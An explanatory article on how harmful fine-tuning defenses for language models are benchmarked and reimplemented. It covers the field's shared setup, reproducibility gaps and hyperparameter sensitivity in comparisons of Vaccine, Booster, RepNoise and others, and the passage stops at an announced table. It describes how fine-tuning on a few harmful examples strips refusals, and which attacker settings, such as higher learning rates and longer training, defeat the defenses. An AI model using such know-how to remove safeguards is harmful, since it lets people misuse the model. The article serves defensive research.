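# Reimplemented baselines and reproducibility in comparisons of harmful fine-tuning defenses

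## What is a harmful fine-tuning defense, and how are two defenses compared?

Harmful fine-tuning means further training a safety-trained language model on data that contains harmful examples. It weakens the model's refusals, so a model that used to refuse requests for help with a violent crime begins to answer them. A harmful fine-tuning defense is any change to the training process, or later repair, that keeps the refusals in place while the model still learns the user's task.

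Companies such as OpenAI offer fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads example questions and answers, and the company trains its own model on them and hosts the customized model. In October and November 2023, several research groups reported that a few harmful examples among the uploads can undo the model's safety training. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) list nearly forty defenses in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey they have kept updating. They consider accidental uploads of harmful text more common than deliberate ones, but the damage to the model is the same.

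### The two-stage pipeline

Most experiments imitate the service in two stages. In the alignment stage, the provider trains a model on an alignment dataset, which pairs harmful questions with safe answers, mostly refusals. In the fine-tuning stage, the provider trains the aligned model again on the user's data. That data has n examples, and the harmful ratio p is the share of them that are harmful. With n = 1,000 and p = 0.1, the user has sent 900 ordinary examples and 100 harmful ones. When p = 0, the second stage is ordinary fine-tuning, which can still make the model less likely to refuse harmful questions.

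The user in this scenario controls only the data. The provider chooses the training algorithm and its settings, and may also have a set of harmful questions and answers for building the defense, as long as they differ from the examples in the attack. The provider could also align the model again after each user's job, but Huang and colleagues argue that providers would avoid this because they would have to repeat the work for every request and the extra training can damage the skill the user paid for.

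The scenario is different for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The attacker runs the fine-tuning, can use only harmful data, and sets the learning rate and the length of training. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) tests its defense in both scenarios and reports the results separately. This is the right practice because a defense that works at the provider's gentle settings may fail at the attacker's.

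Three standard machine-learning terms come up often. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the model's original weights and trains only small added matrices, together called an adapter. A checkpoint is a saved set of trained weights, such as the aligned model at the end of the first stage. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the training data and the starting values of the LoRA matrices.

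### Where a defense can act

Some defenses change the alignment stage. Vaccine, one of the earliest, disturbs the model's internal representations during alignment so that the refusals learn to survive disturbance later. The provider pays for this once, however many customers follow. Other defenses change the fine-tuning stage: Lisa alternates between the user's data and the alignment data, and its extra cost returns with every job. A last group repairs the model after fine-tuning. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Panacea*, for instance, add a perturbation to the weights of the fine-tuned model. (The survey now has a further category, the filtering of harmful text out of the pre-training corpus, but the comparisons at issue here rarely include it.)

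Comparing Vaccine with Lisa therefore requires a full pipeline for each, with ordinary training at the stage the defense does not change. Vaccine's pipeline uses its own alignment followed by ordinary fine-tuning, and Lisa's uses ordinary alignment followed by its own fine-tuning. The undefended baseline, usually labelled SFT for "supervised fine-tuning", uses ordinary training at both stages, as *Antibody* (2026) states. The SFT model still learns to refuse harmful requests during alignment, and the experiment measures how much of that behavior it loses during fine-tuning.

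A table is hard to interpret without the SFT row. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) omits that row and acknowledges that its tables rank three defenses against one another but cannot show how much any of them improves on standard alignment.

### What the two scores measure

The harmful score (HS) is the percentage of a model's answers to harmful test prompts that a judge flags as harmful, so a lower HS is safer. Fine-tune accuracy (FA) is the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the user's own task. An answer on SST2, a set of film-review sentences, is correct if it matches the label "positive" or "negative". An answer on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is correct if the final number is right. A defense must be judged on both scores because a model that refused everything would have a perfect HS but be useless.

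The judge is usually another model. Much of this literature uses a classifier released with BeaverTails, a public dataset of harmful questions with safe and harmful answers. Other papers use GPT-4 to grade each answer on a five-point scale, and a few search the answer for telltale phrases. The survey recommends GPT-4 for researchers who can afford it, because reviewers accept it, and the free classifier for those who can't.

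Every judge makes errors that can affect the scores. When Huang and colleagues tested the BeaverTails classifier as a filter for training data, it missed 7.71% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 3.64% of the harmless ones. These rates do not apply directly to scoring answers, because several published harmful scores are below 2%, and a classifier that wrongly flagged 3.64% of plain refusals could not produce scores that low. Still, some of its classifications of answers are odd. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the alignment-stage defense of the same name, prints several models' answers to a question about hiding a buried body from a cadaver dog. The classifier flagged both the SFT model's answer, which offered a depth in inches, and the Vaccine model's answer, a muddled remark about how deep to bury a Labrador.

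Phrase matching can produce worse errors. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, the keyword list overlaps with the wording of refusals, so a well-formed refusal can score as more harmful than a harmful answer. The label "HS" can also refer to different measures. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) uses it for the share of prompts whose maximum harm probability exceeds 0.4, so 20% on that scale is not necessarily equivalent to 20% on the usual one.

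### How one number in a results table is made

Defense scores from different papers cannot be ranked directly, because the papers test on different attacks and, even for the same type of attack, on different data. For this reason, Huang and colleagues decline in their survey to say which type of defense works best against which attack. Researchers who propose a new defense therefore run the older ones themselves, as baselines, in a setup they choose.

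Take one cell from the main table of the Booster paper: Vaccine, fine-tuned on SST2 with p = 0.1, has a harmful score of 28.3. Vaccine is the baseline here and Booster the new method. (Both come from the same research group, so this is a friendly case, in which the people running the baseline know it well.)

An experiment starts with a base model and an alignment dataset. Huang and colleagues used Llama2-7B without safety training and 5,000 harmful questions with safe answers from BeaverTails. Many other papers start from Llama2-7B-chat, which Meta had already aligned. The choice affects how to interpret a defense's score. According to the survey, a defense tested on the chat version might work only because of some unknown step in Meta's training. Starting from the version without safety training lets researchers apply an alignment-stage defense during alignment itself.

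The experimenter next aligns the model with the defense switched on. Vaccine has a strength setting, ρ, that the experimenter must choose. Huang and colleagues tried 0.1, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and kept 5. The range searched and the test used to pick the best value affect only Vaccine's row of the table. *Antibody* describes Vaccine as a double-LoRA method, in which the experimenter merges the adapter from the alignment stage into the model and trains a fresh one on the user's data. A reimplementation with a single adapter throughout is a slightly different method.

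The experimenter then fine-tunes the aligned checkpoint on the mixed data, here 900 SST2 sentences and 100 harmful examples. This step involves the most choices: the task, n, p, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and the seed, if one is fixed.

The fine-tuned model then answers test prompts, in this case 1,000 from the BeaverTails test set. The experimenter chooses the prompts, the template that wraps them, and whether the model picks its words deterministically or by random sampling. Finally, the judge, a classifier, labels each answer as harmful or not. A harmful score of 28.3 means that it flagged 283 of the 1,000 answers. The matching fine-tune accuracy of 93.69% means that the model labeled 817 of 872 test sentences correctly.

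The same procedure gives 33.7 for SFT, which has no defense, and 8.3 for Booster. Vaccine therefore lowers the score by about five points and Booster by about twenty-five. Huang and colleagues filled the rest of the row by repeating the procedure at other harmful ratios. Vaccine's score rises from 1.3 with clean data to 55.2 at p = 0.2, so the row's average, 28.2, depends on which ratios they included.

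A major advantage of running every defense in one setup is that most of these choices affect them all equally, but each defense must still be tuned separately, and tuning can greatly change the result. With Booster, for example, the harmful score is 8.3 when its main weight, λ, is 5, but 77.2 when λ is 100, which is far worse than with no defense. Researchers with a competing defense who ported Booster (rebuilt it in other code or for another setup) and chose λ badly could report in good faith that it does not work.

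### Three questions behind "reproducible"

Whether such a number is reproducible depends on what "reproducible" means, and the term's definition has varied. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* announces that the Association for Computing Machinery, which awards badges to papers whose results have passed checks, is swapping its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replication". It is safer to ask three plain questions about a defense's score than to rely on these terms.

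*The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) connects getting the same number from the same code with ACM's older term "repeatability", a researcher's ability to repeat her own computation reliably. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (2023) notes that identical code can give different results in a different computing environment, and a new seed changes a training run even on the same machine. The Booster paper contains an unintended test of repeatability. Huang and colleagues say that setting either λ or the step size α to zero turns Booster into SFT. The three resulting versions of SFT in their tables have harmful scores of 27.0, 31.8 and 33.7. Unless some other setting changed between the tables, the same procedure gave scores almost seven points apart, a larger difference than Vaccine's advantage over SFT in the example above.

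Even an exact rerun of a comparison would repeat any bug in the baseline, so it could not show that the result is correct. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) observes that rerunning the same code on the same data makes the same result more likely, but the result can still be wrong if the code or the data contains an error.

In the scheme set out in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023), an alternative implementation run on the same data should give almost the same results. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that includes rebuilt versions of seven defenses, shows how much two implementations can differ. Its developers checked their port of T-Vaccine, a variant of Vaccine that perturbs only selected layers, against a published result for Llama-2-7B at a harmful ratio of 10%. The port had a harmful score of 7% and an accuracy of 91.2%, while the T-Vaccine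 paper reported 14.97% and 92.4%. The developers took this as confirmation that their implementation works. The result is fair evidence for the broad claim that T-Vaccine protects the model, but much weaker evidence for a ranking, because a competitor with a harmful score of 10% would beat T-Vaccine on the original number and lose to it on the port's.

Somebody choosing a defense needs to know whether the ranking holds in a different setup, because their model and data will not exactly match any paper's. The corresponding criterion in the same scheme is that another implementation, on different data, should yield the same results or at least the same findings. Here the finding is the order of the methods, which could hold even if every score changed. In the Booster paper, the order does not always hold, although one team ran everything. The table below gives harmful scores for Llama2-7B with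 n = 1,000.

| Method | SST2, p = 0.1 | GSM8K, p = 0.05 | GSM8K, p = 0.1 | GSM8K, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 33.7 | 14.8 | 23.2 | 40.0 |
| RepNoise | 32.1 | 16.6 | 23.8 | 34.9 |
| Vaccine | 28.3 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 24.6 |
| Lisa | 23.7 | 4.9 | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| Booster | 8.3 | 7.7 | 9.5 | 17.3 |

On SST2, Booster is the safest method by fifteen points. On GSM8K, the safest method is Vaccine at p = 0.05, Booster at p = 0.1 and Lisa at p = 0.2, though all three are within one point of each other at p = 0.1. RepNoise, another alignment-stage defense, is slightly better than no defense in two of the columns and slightly worse in the other two. Fine-tune accuracy complicates the ranking further, since Lisa has low harmful scores on GSM8K but the lowest accuracy of the five methods.

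The length of the attack can also change which defense ranks higher. In the open-weight tests by Nguyen and colleagues, their own defense, BECON, has a harmful score of 3.43 after ten passes through the harmful data, against 16.31 for RepNoise (lower is better). After twenty passes, BECON is at 27.47 and RepNoise at 15.74. A paper that tested only one of these lengths would have reported a clear win for one defense and missed the reversal.

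## How did one group's code become the common setup?

Much of the setup behind the Booster numbers comes from one laboratory. Between February and September 2024, Tiansheng Huang, Ling Liu and their colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology released four defenses: Vaccine, Lisa, Antidote and Booster. They also wrote the survey, which offers newcomers a "common experiment setup". Each new paper ran some of the group's earlier defenses as baselines, so the testing setup carried over from one paper to the next.

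### Four papers and their settings

The first Vaccine experiments already used most of what became the common setup. The group aligned Llama2-7B on safe answers from BeaverTails, mixed unsafe BeaverTails answers into SST2, GSM8K or AGNEWS (news articles to sort by topic), and scored the result with the BeaverTails classifier. The group also set the defaults of n = 1,000 and p = 0.1 in these experiments. For Lisa, it kept all these datasets and the classifier and added AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions.

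The third defense repairs a model after fine-tuning by setting to zero the weights that matter most for harmful answers. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, follow Vaccine in using LoRA and take their two scores from Lisa. They again use BeaverTails for alignment, attack and testing. The numerical defaults, however, kept moving:

| Default setting | Vaccine | Lisa | Antidote | Booster |
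|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public, 2024 | February | May | August | September |
| User examples, n | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful ratio, p | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| LoRA rank | 8 | 8 | 256 | 32 |
| Fine-tuning learning rate | 1e-5 | 1e-5 | 1e-4 | 1e-5 |
| Passes through the SST2 data | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Even the "20 epochs" in the last row covers a tenfold difference in the length of the attack, measured in model updates. For Lisa, the group trained on 5,000 examples in batches of five, which makes 20,000 updates over 20 epochs. For Booster, they used 1,000 examples in batches of ten, which makes 2,000 updates.

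The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, matters most for judging the defenses. For Antidote, Huang and colleagues first raised the learning rate while holding the number of passes at 20, then raised the number of passes while holding the rate at 1e-5. Both changes tended to raise the harmful scores of Vaccine, RepNoise, Lisa and LDIFS, a defense that keeps the fine-tuned model's internal representations close to those of the aligned model. The main Antidote comparison used a plausible rate of 1e-4, and Vaccine, which the same group had invented, did not lower the average harmful score there. It was 73.7 with Vaccine and 73.5 with no defense.

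Booster appeared sixteen days after Antidote and returned to a learning rate of 1e-5, citing Vaccine. This choice is defensible for SST2, where the undefended model still labels 93% of the sentences correctly at the lower rate, but harder to defend for GSM8K. The Vaccine experiments used 50 passes over the GSM8K training data because the task takes longer to learn. Booster used only 20, and its undefended model solves about 16% of the problems, compared with 22% to 23% in the Vaccine and Lisa experiments. Other settings changed too, but a user who wanted a better mathematics model would probably have trained it for longer, and longer training weakens these defenses.

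### The recipe in the Booster paper

The earlier Vaccine example already used the main defaults of Huang and colleagues: unaligned Llama2-7B, 5,000 alignment examples, SST2 with n = 1,000 and p = 0.1, and 1,000 BeaverTails test prompts. The group also set aside another 5,000 questions with harmful answers for the defenses that need them. Both stages train a LoRA adapter for 20 epochs in batches of ten, using AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1. The learning rate is 5e-4 for alignment and 1e-5 for fine-tuning.

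The adapter has rank 32 and alpha 4. Rank is the inner width of the added matrices, which determines how many numbers training can adjust. Alpha controls how strongly the adapter affects the model. Standard LoRA code multiplies the adapter's output by alpha divided by rank, which here is 4/32, or 0.125. Someone who copied the rank but set alpha to 32 would multiply the output by 1, which is eight times as much and acts rather like a higher learning rate. If a paper reports only the rank, readers can't tell what scaling it used.

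The Booster pairs come from an enriched version of BeaverTails that Rosati and colleagues had made for their own defense, RepNoise. The Booster paper links to a copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, in the same anonymous account where the group had put Vaccine's checkpoints. For Antidote, the group had simply selected BeaverTails answers by their "safe" or "unsafe" labels.

This change of data may have had a large effect. When the user's data contains nothing harmful, the undefended model has a harmful score of 52.3 in the Antidote experiments and 1.3 in the Booster experiments. The lower learning rate can't fully explain the difference, since the Vaccine and Lisa experiments used the same rate as Booster and gave scores of 48.6 and 34.6. The new pairs are a likely cause, although the LoRA rank and other settings also changed. The switch is easy to miss because the Booster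 paper's appendix names only BeaverTails as the source of the alignment data. A team that downloaded the original dataset would align a noticeably different model.

### What the repositories add

Huang, Hu and Liu's *Vaccine* repository (2024) contains both the code for the paper and tools for evaluating other defenses. Following its short instructions, the user builds the SST2, GSM8K and AGNEWS data, aligns a model with Vaccine, and fine-tunes it on 1,000 SST2 examples with 10% harmful data. A second pair of scripts does the same for the undefended baseline.

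Huang and colleagues' instructions for Booster are nearly identical. The data folders and the division into alignment and fine-tuning scripts are the same, and the training code again extends Hugging Face's standard trainer. The main new step is downloading the alignment data. Anyone who has one of these defenses running can run the other with little extra work, which is a good reason to include both in a results table.

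It is harder to establish how many teams have done so. A fork is a copy of a repository that GitHub records as derived from the original. The tracking site beam lists 52 stars and six forks for *git-disl/Vaccine*, and another tracking site lists 33 stars and one fork for *git-disl/Booster*. These counts are rough and miss anyone who copies the files into a new project, but seven forks are weak evidence that the field runs on inherited code. Neither set of instructions acknowledges code from another group, so they can't be used to trace earlier borrowing either.

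The public Antidote code on git-disl, the group's GitHub account, is labeled "unofficial re-implementation", even though the group itself developed the method. It did so with Dolby Laboratories, which may explain why the original code isn't there. A researcher who downloads the public version as a baseline is therefore not running the original code.

### Settings that nobody chose

Researchers who adopt BeaverTails or the harmful score do so knowingly and normally cite the source. The group promoted the two scores openly. In the survey, Huang and colleagues advocate the names "harmful score" and "fine-tune accuracy" because they are immediately clear and fit in a table. But researchers can adopt other parts of the setup without deciding to.

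The prompt template is the most visible of these. The same template surrounds every question during alignment, fine-tuning and testing, and presents each one as an instruction paired with an input. Huang and colleagues print it in the Booster appendix, so readers can copy it or reject it. But the model sees harmful test questions in the same format in which it learned to refuse them, so a team that reuses the template won't find out whether the model would still refuse those questions without it.

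Neither the setup section of the Booster paper nor its appendix on experimental details gives a seed or a decoding rule, which determines how the model picks each word of its answer. A team has to choose both unless it runs the scripts and uses whatever settings they contain. If the scripts fix the order of the training data, every paper that uses them tests the same order, and the results will look more consistent than they are.

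Example commands can also turn into defaults. The Vaccine instructions use a strength of ρ = 2, but the group chose ρ = 5 after a search for the Booster paper. In the group's tests, raising ρ from 2 to 5 lowered Vaccine's harmful score from 49.0 to 46.2 and its accuracy by less than a point. Other researchers who ran the example as printed would be comparing their new method with a slightly weakened Vaccine, and readers couldn't tell this from the results table.

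### How common is the common setup?

Few others were using the group's setup when it wrote the survey. The late 2024 edition lists 27 defenses, with the harmful dataset, type of starting model and form of training used for each. Only five, the group's own four and T-Vaccine, use BeaverTails as the sole harmful dataset, start from an unaligned model and train only with LoRA.

| Defense | Harmful dataset, as listed | Starting model | Training |
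|---|---|---|---|
| T-Vaccine | BeaverTails | unaligned | LoRA |
| SAFT | BeaverTails | aligned | LoRA |
| SafetyLock | HH-RLHF | unaligned | LoRA |
| Seal | Anthropic red-teaming data | aligned | LoRA |
| ML-LR | generated with GPT-4 | aligned | LoRA |
| SaLoRA | Alpaca | aligned | LoRA |
| Freeze+ | Alpaca and Dolly | aligned | LoRA |
| RSN-Tune | GSM8K | aligned | all weights |

Alpaca, Dolly and GSM8K are ordinary training data, but fine-tuning on them can also weaken refusals. LoRA was nearly universal by then, but it is a standard technique, so its use isn't evidence of the group's influence. Six of the eight start from a model that its developer had already aligned.

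In their survey, Huang and colleagues warn readers who start from plain Llama2-7B that reviewers may ask for results on the chat version, which they call the mainstream choice. Their "common experiment setup" is closer to a list of options, with eight sources of alignment or harmful data, eight user tasks and eleven benchmarks. They also complain that papers generally use different methodologies, and they call for a standard benchmark.

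By 2026, researchers outside the group had adopted parts of its setup, though seldom all of it. The pipeline and vocabulary spread more widely than the exact numbers. *Antibody* keeps the two-stage undefended baseline, and the TamperBench developers checked their T-Vaccine port at the group's usual harmful ratio. Nguyen and colleagues keep the harmful score but add open-weight attacks, while *Beyond Average Safety* uses the label "HS" for a different measure.

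In a count of 24 defenses for SafeTuneBed, a toolkit for comparing them, over 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other method used. This seems to contradict the idea of a common setup.

That figure is compatible with a shared core, because one extra dataset makes a combination unique. Vaccine's first tests used three user tasks, and Lisa's used the same three plus AlpacaEval. These count as two different combinations, although the papers come from one laboratory and share BeaverTails, SST2, AGNEWS, GSM8K and the judge. In the survey's table, 26 of the 27 defenses have an entry for the harmful dataset, and 13 of those entries appear only once. Adding the user task and the test prompts to the comparison could raise that share but not lower it.

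The two counts also cover different sets of papers. The 24 defenses come from the whole field, including researchers who never followed the Georgia Tech papers, while the shared core is found mainly in papers that use Vaccine, Lisa or Booster as baselines. As a result, single table cells are easier to compare than whole papers. If two papers both report Vaccine on SST2 with Llama2-7B at p = 0.1, that cell is worth comparing. Their headline averages usually cover different tasks and harmful ratios, so a difference between the averages means little.

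### Cheap comparisons, shared mistakes

The recipe's great advantage is that it takes little compute. Huang and colleagues report in the Booster paper that aligning a model with Vaccine takes 1.06 hours and each fine-tuning run takes another 0.10. One aligned checkpoint serves every run, so the training for a table row with five harmful ratios takes about an hour and a half. RepNoise needs a little over three hours for the same row, and 72 GB of GPU memory. A university group can run several baselines with these requirements.

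Cost also shapes the survey's advice. Huang and colleagues rank reinforcement learning from human feedback first among training methods, ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights second, and LoRA last. They recommend the GPT-4 judge and broad benchmarks such as MT-Bench to teams that can afford them. Their own setup uses the cheaper option in each case. They say the advice comes from "bitter submission experience" with reviewers who questioned their setups. Part of the setup's appeal is probably that it has already passed review at a major conference, which gives other researchers some protection from the same questions.

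A weakness in the shared recipe recurs in every paper that uses it. BeaverTails supplies the alignment questions, the harmful examples in the attack and the test prompts, and the judge was released with it. It also supplies the harmful answers that Booster and RepNoise train on. These differ from the attacker's examples but come from the same distribution, so the defender has in effect already seen the kind of attack it will face. Booster depends heavily on these answers. Its harmful score rises from 5.1 to 54.0 when the defender has only 20 of them instead of 50. Vaccine doesn't use harmful answers. Ranking Booster and Vaccine under this recipe therefore assumes that the defender can anticipate the attack, and more papers with the same data would repeat that assumption without testing it.

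When papers share data, scripts and a judge, their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests. Suppose that k papers each estimate a defense's advantage with an error of variance σ², and that any two of these errors have correlation r. The variance of their average is then σ²[r + (1 − r)/k]. With ten papers and r = 0.5, the variance is 0.55σ², about the same as for two independent papers. Adding more papers can't reduce the variance below rσ², because averaging doesn't remove an error that they all share. Nobody has measured r for this literature, so 0.5 is only an illustration, but r is unlikely to be zero for papers that use the same test prompts and classifier.

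Disagreement is more informative. If two teams follow the same recipe and get very different scores for Vaccine, the gap must come from chance or from a difference in code or settings, because the attack and the test data are the same.

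## How do rival authors rebuild and tune Vaccine, RepNoise and SafeInstr?

The name of a defense doesn't specify many of the experiment's settings. A team running Vaccine has to choose how strongly to disturb the model, and a team running SafeInstr has to choose how many safe examples to add. Two teams can therefore both report results for "Vaccine" in good faith after training quite different models.

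### Vaccine: how hard to push

Vaccine's inventors at Georgia Tech blame the loss of refusals on what they call harmful embedding drift. Embeddings here are the internal representations that each layer of the model passes to the next. Training on harmful examples shifts the embeddings of the alignment prompts, and the refusals that depend on them stop working. Vaccine prepares the model by disturbing its embeddings during alignment. Its objective is

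min over w, max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of f(w, ε)

where w stands for the trainable weights, f for the loss on the alignment data, ε for a disturbance added to the embeddings, and ρ for the largest size that the disturbance may have. In words, the algorithm looks for the most damaging push of size ρ and trains the model to refuse in spite of it.

Each Vaccine training step needs two passes through the model. The first finds the direction in which a perturbation would raise the loss fastest. The second adds a perturbation of length ρ in that direction, recomputes the loss and updates the weights. Huang and colleagues found that this roughly doubles the alignment time, so a reimplementation that runs as fast as ordinary alignment probably contains a bug.

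A rival reimplementing Vaccine must choose ρ, the size of the perturbation added to the model's embeddings. When ρ is zero, Vaccine is ordinary alignment, and when ρ is very large, the model may never learn to refuse. Because ρ is an absolute length, the same value disturbs a model with small embeddings much more than one with large embeddings, so a value that works for Llama2-7B may not work for other models.

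Vaccine was designed for a provider that uses LoRA to align an unaligned model itself, with only harmful questions and safe answers as data. The Booster experiments stay close to that design, and Vaccine's own inventors searched over five values of ρ, so this is about as favorable a test as a baseline can get.

In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) propose a defense that keeps the model's final internal state on a few dangerous questions close to that of the aligned model. They used the official configurations for the baselines Vaccine, Lisa and Booster, but ran them on Llama3.1-8B. Calling Vaccine's configuration "official" leaves its ρ unclear, since the repository's example command and the Booster paper use different values.

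Poor scores for Vaccine could reflect a weakness in the method rather than a faulty reimplementation. Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on 500 harmful examples while penalizing embedding drift in every layer. Between steps 120 and 480, the drift stayed at about 35 but the harmful score rose from 12 to 59, so limiting drift did not preserve the model's refusals. This result weakens the reasoning behind Vaccine, but it does not test the method directly, because Vaccine leaves the fine-tuning stage unchanged and tries to make refusals survive drift.

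### RepNoise: what to destroy, and how much

Domenic Rosati and colleagues published RepNoise in 2024 to protect open-weight models. It aims to remove the information an attacker could use to rebuild harmful behavior. Training keeps the loss on harmless answers low so that the model stays useful, raises the loss on harmful answers, and pushes the model's representations of harmful text towards Gaussian noise. The noise term uses maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two sets of samples are. Two weights, α and β, set the strength of the harmful-data terms relative to the harmless-data term.

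Rival authors who rebuild RepNoise have to supply harmful answers as well as safe ones, and choose weights for the two loss terms that use the harmful answers. Too little weight on these terms leaves the harmful knowledge intact, while too much can damage the model. RepNoise's inventors warned that the method is sensitive to its settings.

RepNoise was designed for the already aligned Llama-2-7B-chat and trained all of the model's weights. In the original experiments, the attacker then fine-tuned the released model on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The Booster experiments instead apply RepNoise to an unaligned Llama2-7B with LoRA adapters, and 90% of the user's data is film reviews. Huang and colleagues report using α = 1 and β = 0.001 for RepNoise. They list the values they searched for Vaccine and Lisa, but not for RepNoise.

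RepNoise barely improves on the undefended baseline in those experiments. This could mean that the method is weak against this attack, that LoRA cannot implement it properly, or that the weights α and β were wrong for the new setup. A search over α and β would have separated the last explanation from the other two. One RepNoise model took 2.78 hours to align and fine-tune, so testing every combination of five values for each weight would take about 70 hours, compared with less than six hours for testing five values of ρ for Vaccine.

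### SafeInstr: how many examples, and of what

In SafeInstr, which some rival papers call SafeInstruct, the provider adds harmful questions with safe answers to the user's data and runs ordinary fine-tuning on the mixture. The method has no objective of its own, so anyone rebuilding it chooses only which examples to add and how many.

SafeInstr comes from Federico Bianchi and colleagues' 2023 work on safety-tuned Llamas, which dealt with a milder problem because no attacker was adding harmful answers to the training data. They taught a Llama model without safety training to follow ordinary instructions, and found that including a few hundred safe examples among some 20,000 instructions made it much safer. They also found that too many safe examples make a model refuse innocent questions that merely sound dangerous.

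Later teams kept SafeInstr's recipe but interpreted the amount of safety data differently. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) tried 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 examples from Bianchi and colleagues' collection. Their own method repairs a fine-tuned model by blending its least safe layers with those of a safety-trained one. The user data in their tests is harmless, so SafeInstr faces roughly the problem it was made for, except that the models are already aligned. A fixed number of examples is still a different share of each dataset. Djuhera and colleagues report that 2,500 examples equal 28% of the GSM8K data but only 1.2% of PubMedQA, a much larger set of biomedical questions.

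Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak to Protect*, implemented SafeInstr by adding 100 safe examples to 1,000 user examples. They cited the original work for the 10% figure and did not search for a better one. They kept the number at 100 as they raised the harmful ratio p, so the training data had one safe example for each harmful one at p = 0.1 and one for every five at p = 0.5. SafeInstr's harmful score rises steeply over that range. Their own defense trains a safety adapter on 2,500 refusals. The provider in their scenario owns 5,000 refusals and could have used more of them for SafeInstr, although this would have made every user's training job longer.

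*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the GuardSpace defense, uses the smallest amount of safe data. It describes adding safe examples "amounting to 10% of the harmful portion" of the data. With 1,000 user examples and p = 0.1, that is ten safe examples for 100 harmful ones, a tenth of what Ham and colleagues used for an attack of the same size.

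The description of SafeInstr may be inexact. Clean user data has no harmful portion, so SafeInstr should add no safe examples and match ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. But on clean data, Zhang and colleagues report a harmful score of 5.2 and an accuracy of 20.5% for SafeInstr, against 8.8 and 24.6% for ordinary LoRA. Either they added some safe examples, or two runs of the same procedure differed by this much. A reader repeating the port would not know whether to use 10 examples or 100.

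### Lisa and Booster

Lisa and Booster often share a table with the other three, and both have settings that can make or break them.

Lisa alternates between training on alignment data and training on user data. It limits how far each phase moves the model by adding a penalty, (ρ/2)‖w − w′‖², where w′ denotes the weights at the end of the previous phase. This ρ is unrelated to Vaccine's. A larger value holds the model closer to its earlier weights, which should protect refusals and may slow learning of the user's task. Rival authors must also decide how to divide the training steps between the two kinds of data.

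Booster works during alignment and uses harmful answers to rehearse the attack. Its objective is

f(w) + λ[h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)]

where f is the loss on safe answers and h the loss on harmful ones. The second h is the harmful loss after one imagined training step of length α on harmful data. The bracket therefore measures how much an attacker would gain from that step, and λ sets how hard training works to shrink the gain. Huang and colleagues use λ = 5 and α = 0.1 by default.

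The formula alone is not enough to reproduce the method faithfully. Its exact gradient contains second derivatives, which are slow to compute, and the published algorithm leaves them out and combines three ordinary gradients at each step. A programmer who applied automatic differentiation to the formula would get a slower and slightly different method.

Small changes to the formula can also ruin training. In an early attempt, Huang and colleagues maximized the harmful loss after the simulated step, much as the rival defense TAR does, instead of reducing the attacker's gain. Training became unstable, and the model eventually repeated a single word whatever the prompt.

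### When the setting moves

Most ports move a defense to a new model, a new kind of training or a new attack. Zhang and colleagues provide a rare measurement of how much the starting model can matter. They ran Lisa from both an unaligned Llama-2 and the chat version. Averaged over three tasks, the harmful score was 30.0 from the unaligned model and 12.8 from the chat version. The procedures differ a little, since the unaligned model needs an alignment phase first, but both results are labeled Lisa. Readers would judge the method very differently depending on which result a paper reported.

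The adapter settings can also change, which is easier to overlook. Lu and colleagues used LoRA with rank 16 and a LoRA alpha of 16 for every method, which makes the scaling eight times that of the Booster recipe. Booster's simulated step has a fixed length α in the space of the trainable weights, so under the new scaling it changes the model's output roughly eight times as much.

That could matter a great deal, because in Huang and colleagues' own tests, raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 lifted Booster's harmful score from 8.3 to 72.4. The official α may therefore have been far too large for the new adapters. Batch size and model changed as well, so the scaling is only one possible reason why Booster did little better than no defense in Lu and colleagues' comparison. The learning rate may also differ from the official one. Lu and colleagues used 1e-5 for all methods, whereas Booster's official recipe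 aligns the model at 5e-4. If the common rate also covered the alignment stage, Booster was aligned at a fiftieth of the intended learning rate.

Ham and colleagues left Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster out of their main tables because all three change how a provider aligns a model, while their scenario begins with Llama3-8B-Instruct, which is already aligned. They tested the three separately on Llama3-8B. They also took the provider's harmful data from a different dataset than the attacker's, which removes an advantage that Booster and RepNoise have under the Georgia Tech recipe.

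All three defenses scored badly there, with harmful scores near 60. Ham and colleagues may be right to blame the change of dataset, but their table compares the three only with their own method, not with an undefended model trained from the same starting point. The three defended models also solve only 27% to 40% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 62.8% for Llama3-8B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. Something besides the choice of harmful data probably went wrong, or the models started out much weaker.

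Even RepNoise's lead author, Rosati, has tested it in a setting far from its original one. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies RepNoise and eight other methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measures how quickly an attacker can restore the model's knowledge of dangerous biology. The model defended with RepNoise starts at 32.5% accuracy on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge, and an attacker using a learning rate of 5e-6 raises this to about 63% in 40 steps.

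At the lowest rate, 1e-6, the same attack reaches only 46.8% after 510 steps. This is useful evidence of how well RepNoise withholds knowledge, but much weaker evidence of how well it serves its original purpose, which was to stop a chat model from learning to answer harmful requests, so the number does not belong in a table of harmful scores.

### Who gets tuned

The comparisons differ widely in how much searching the experimenters did for each method. The table shows what they report.

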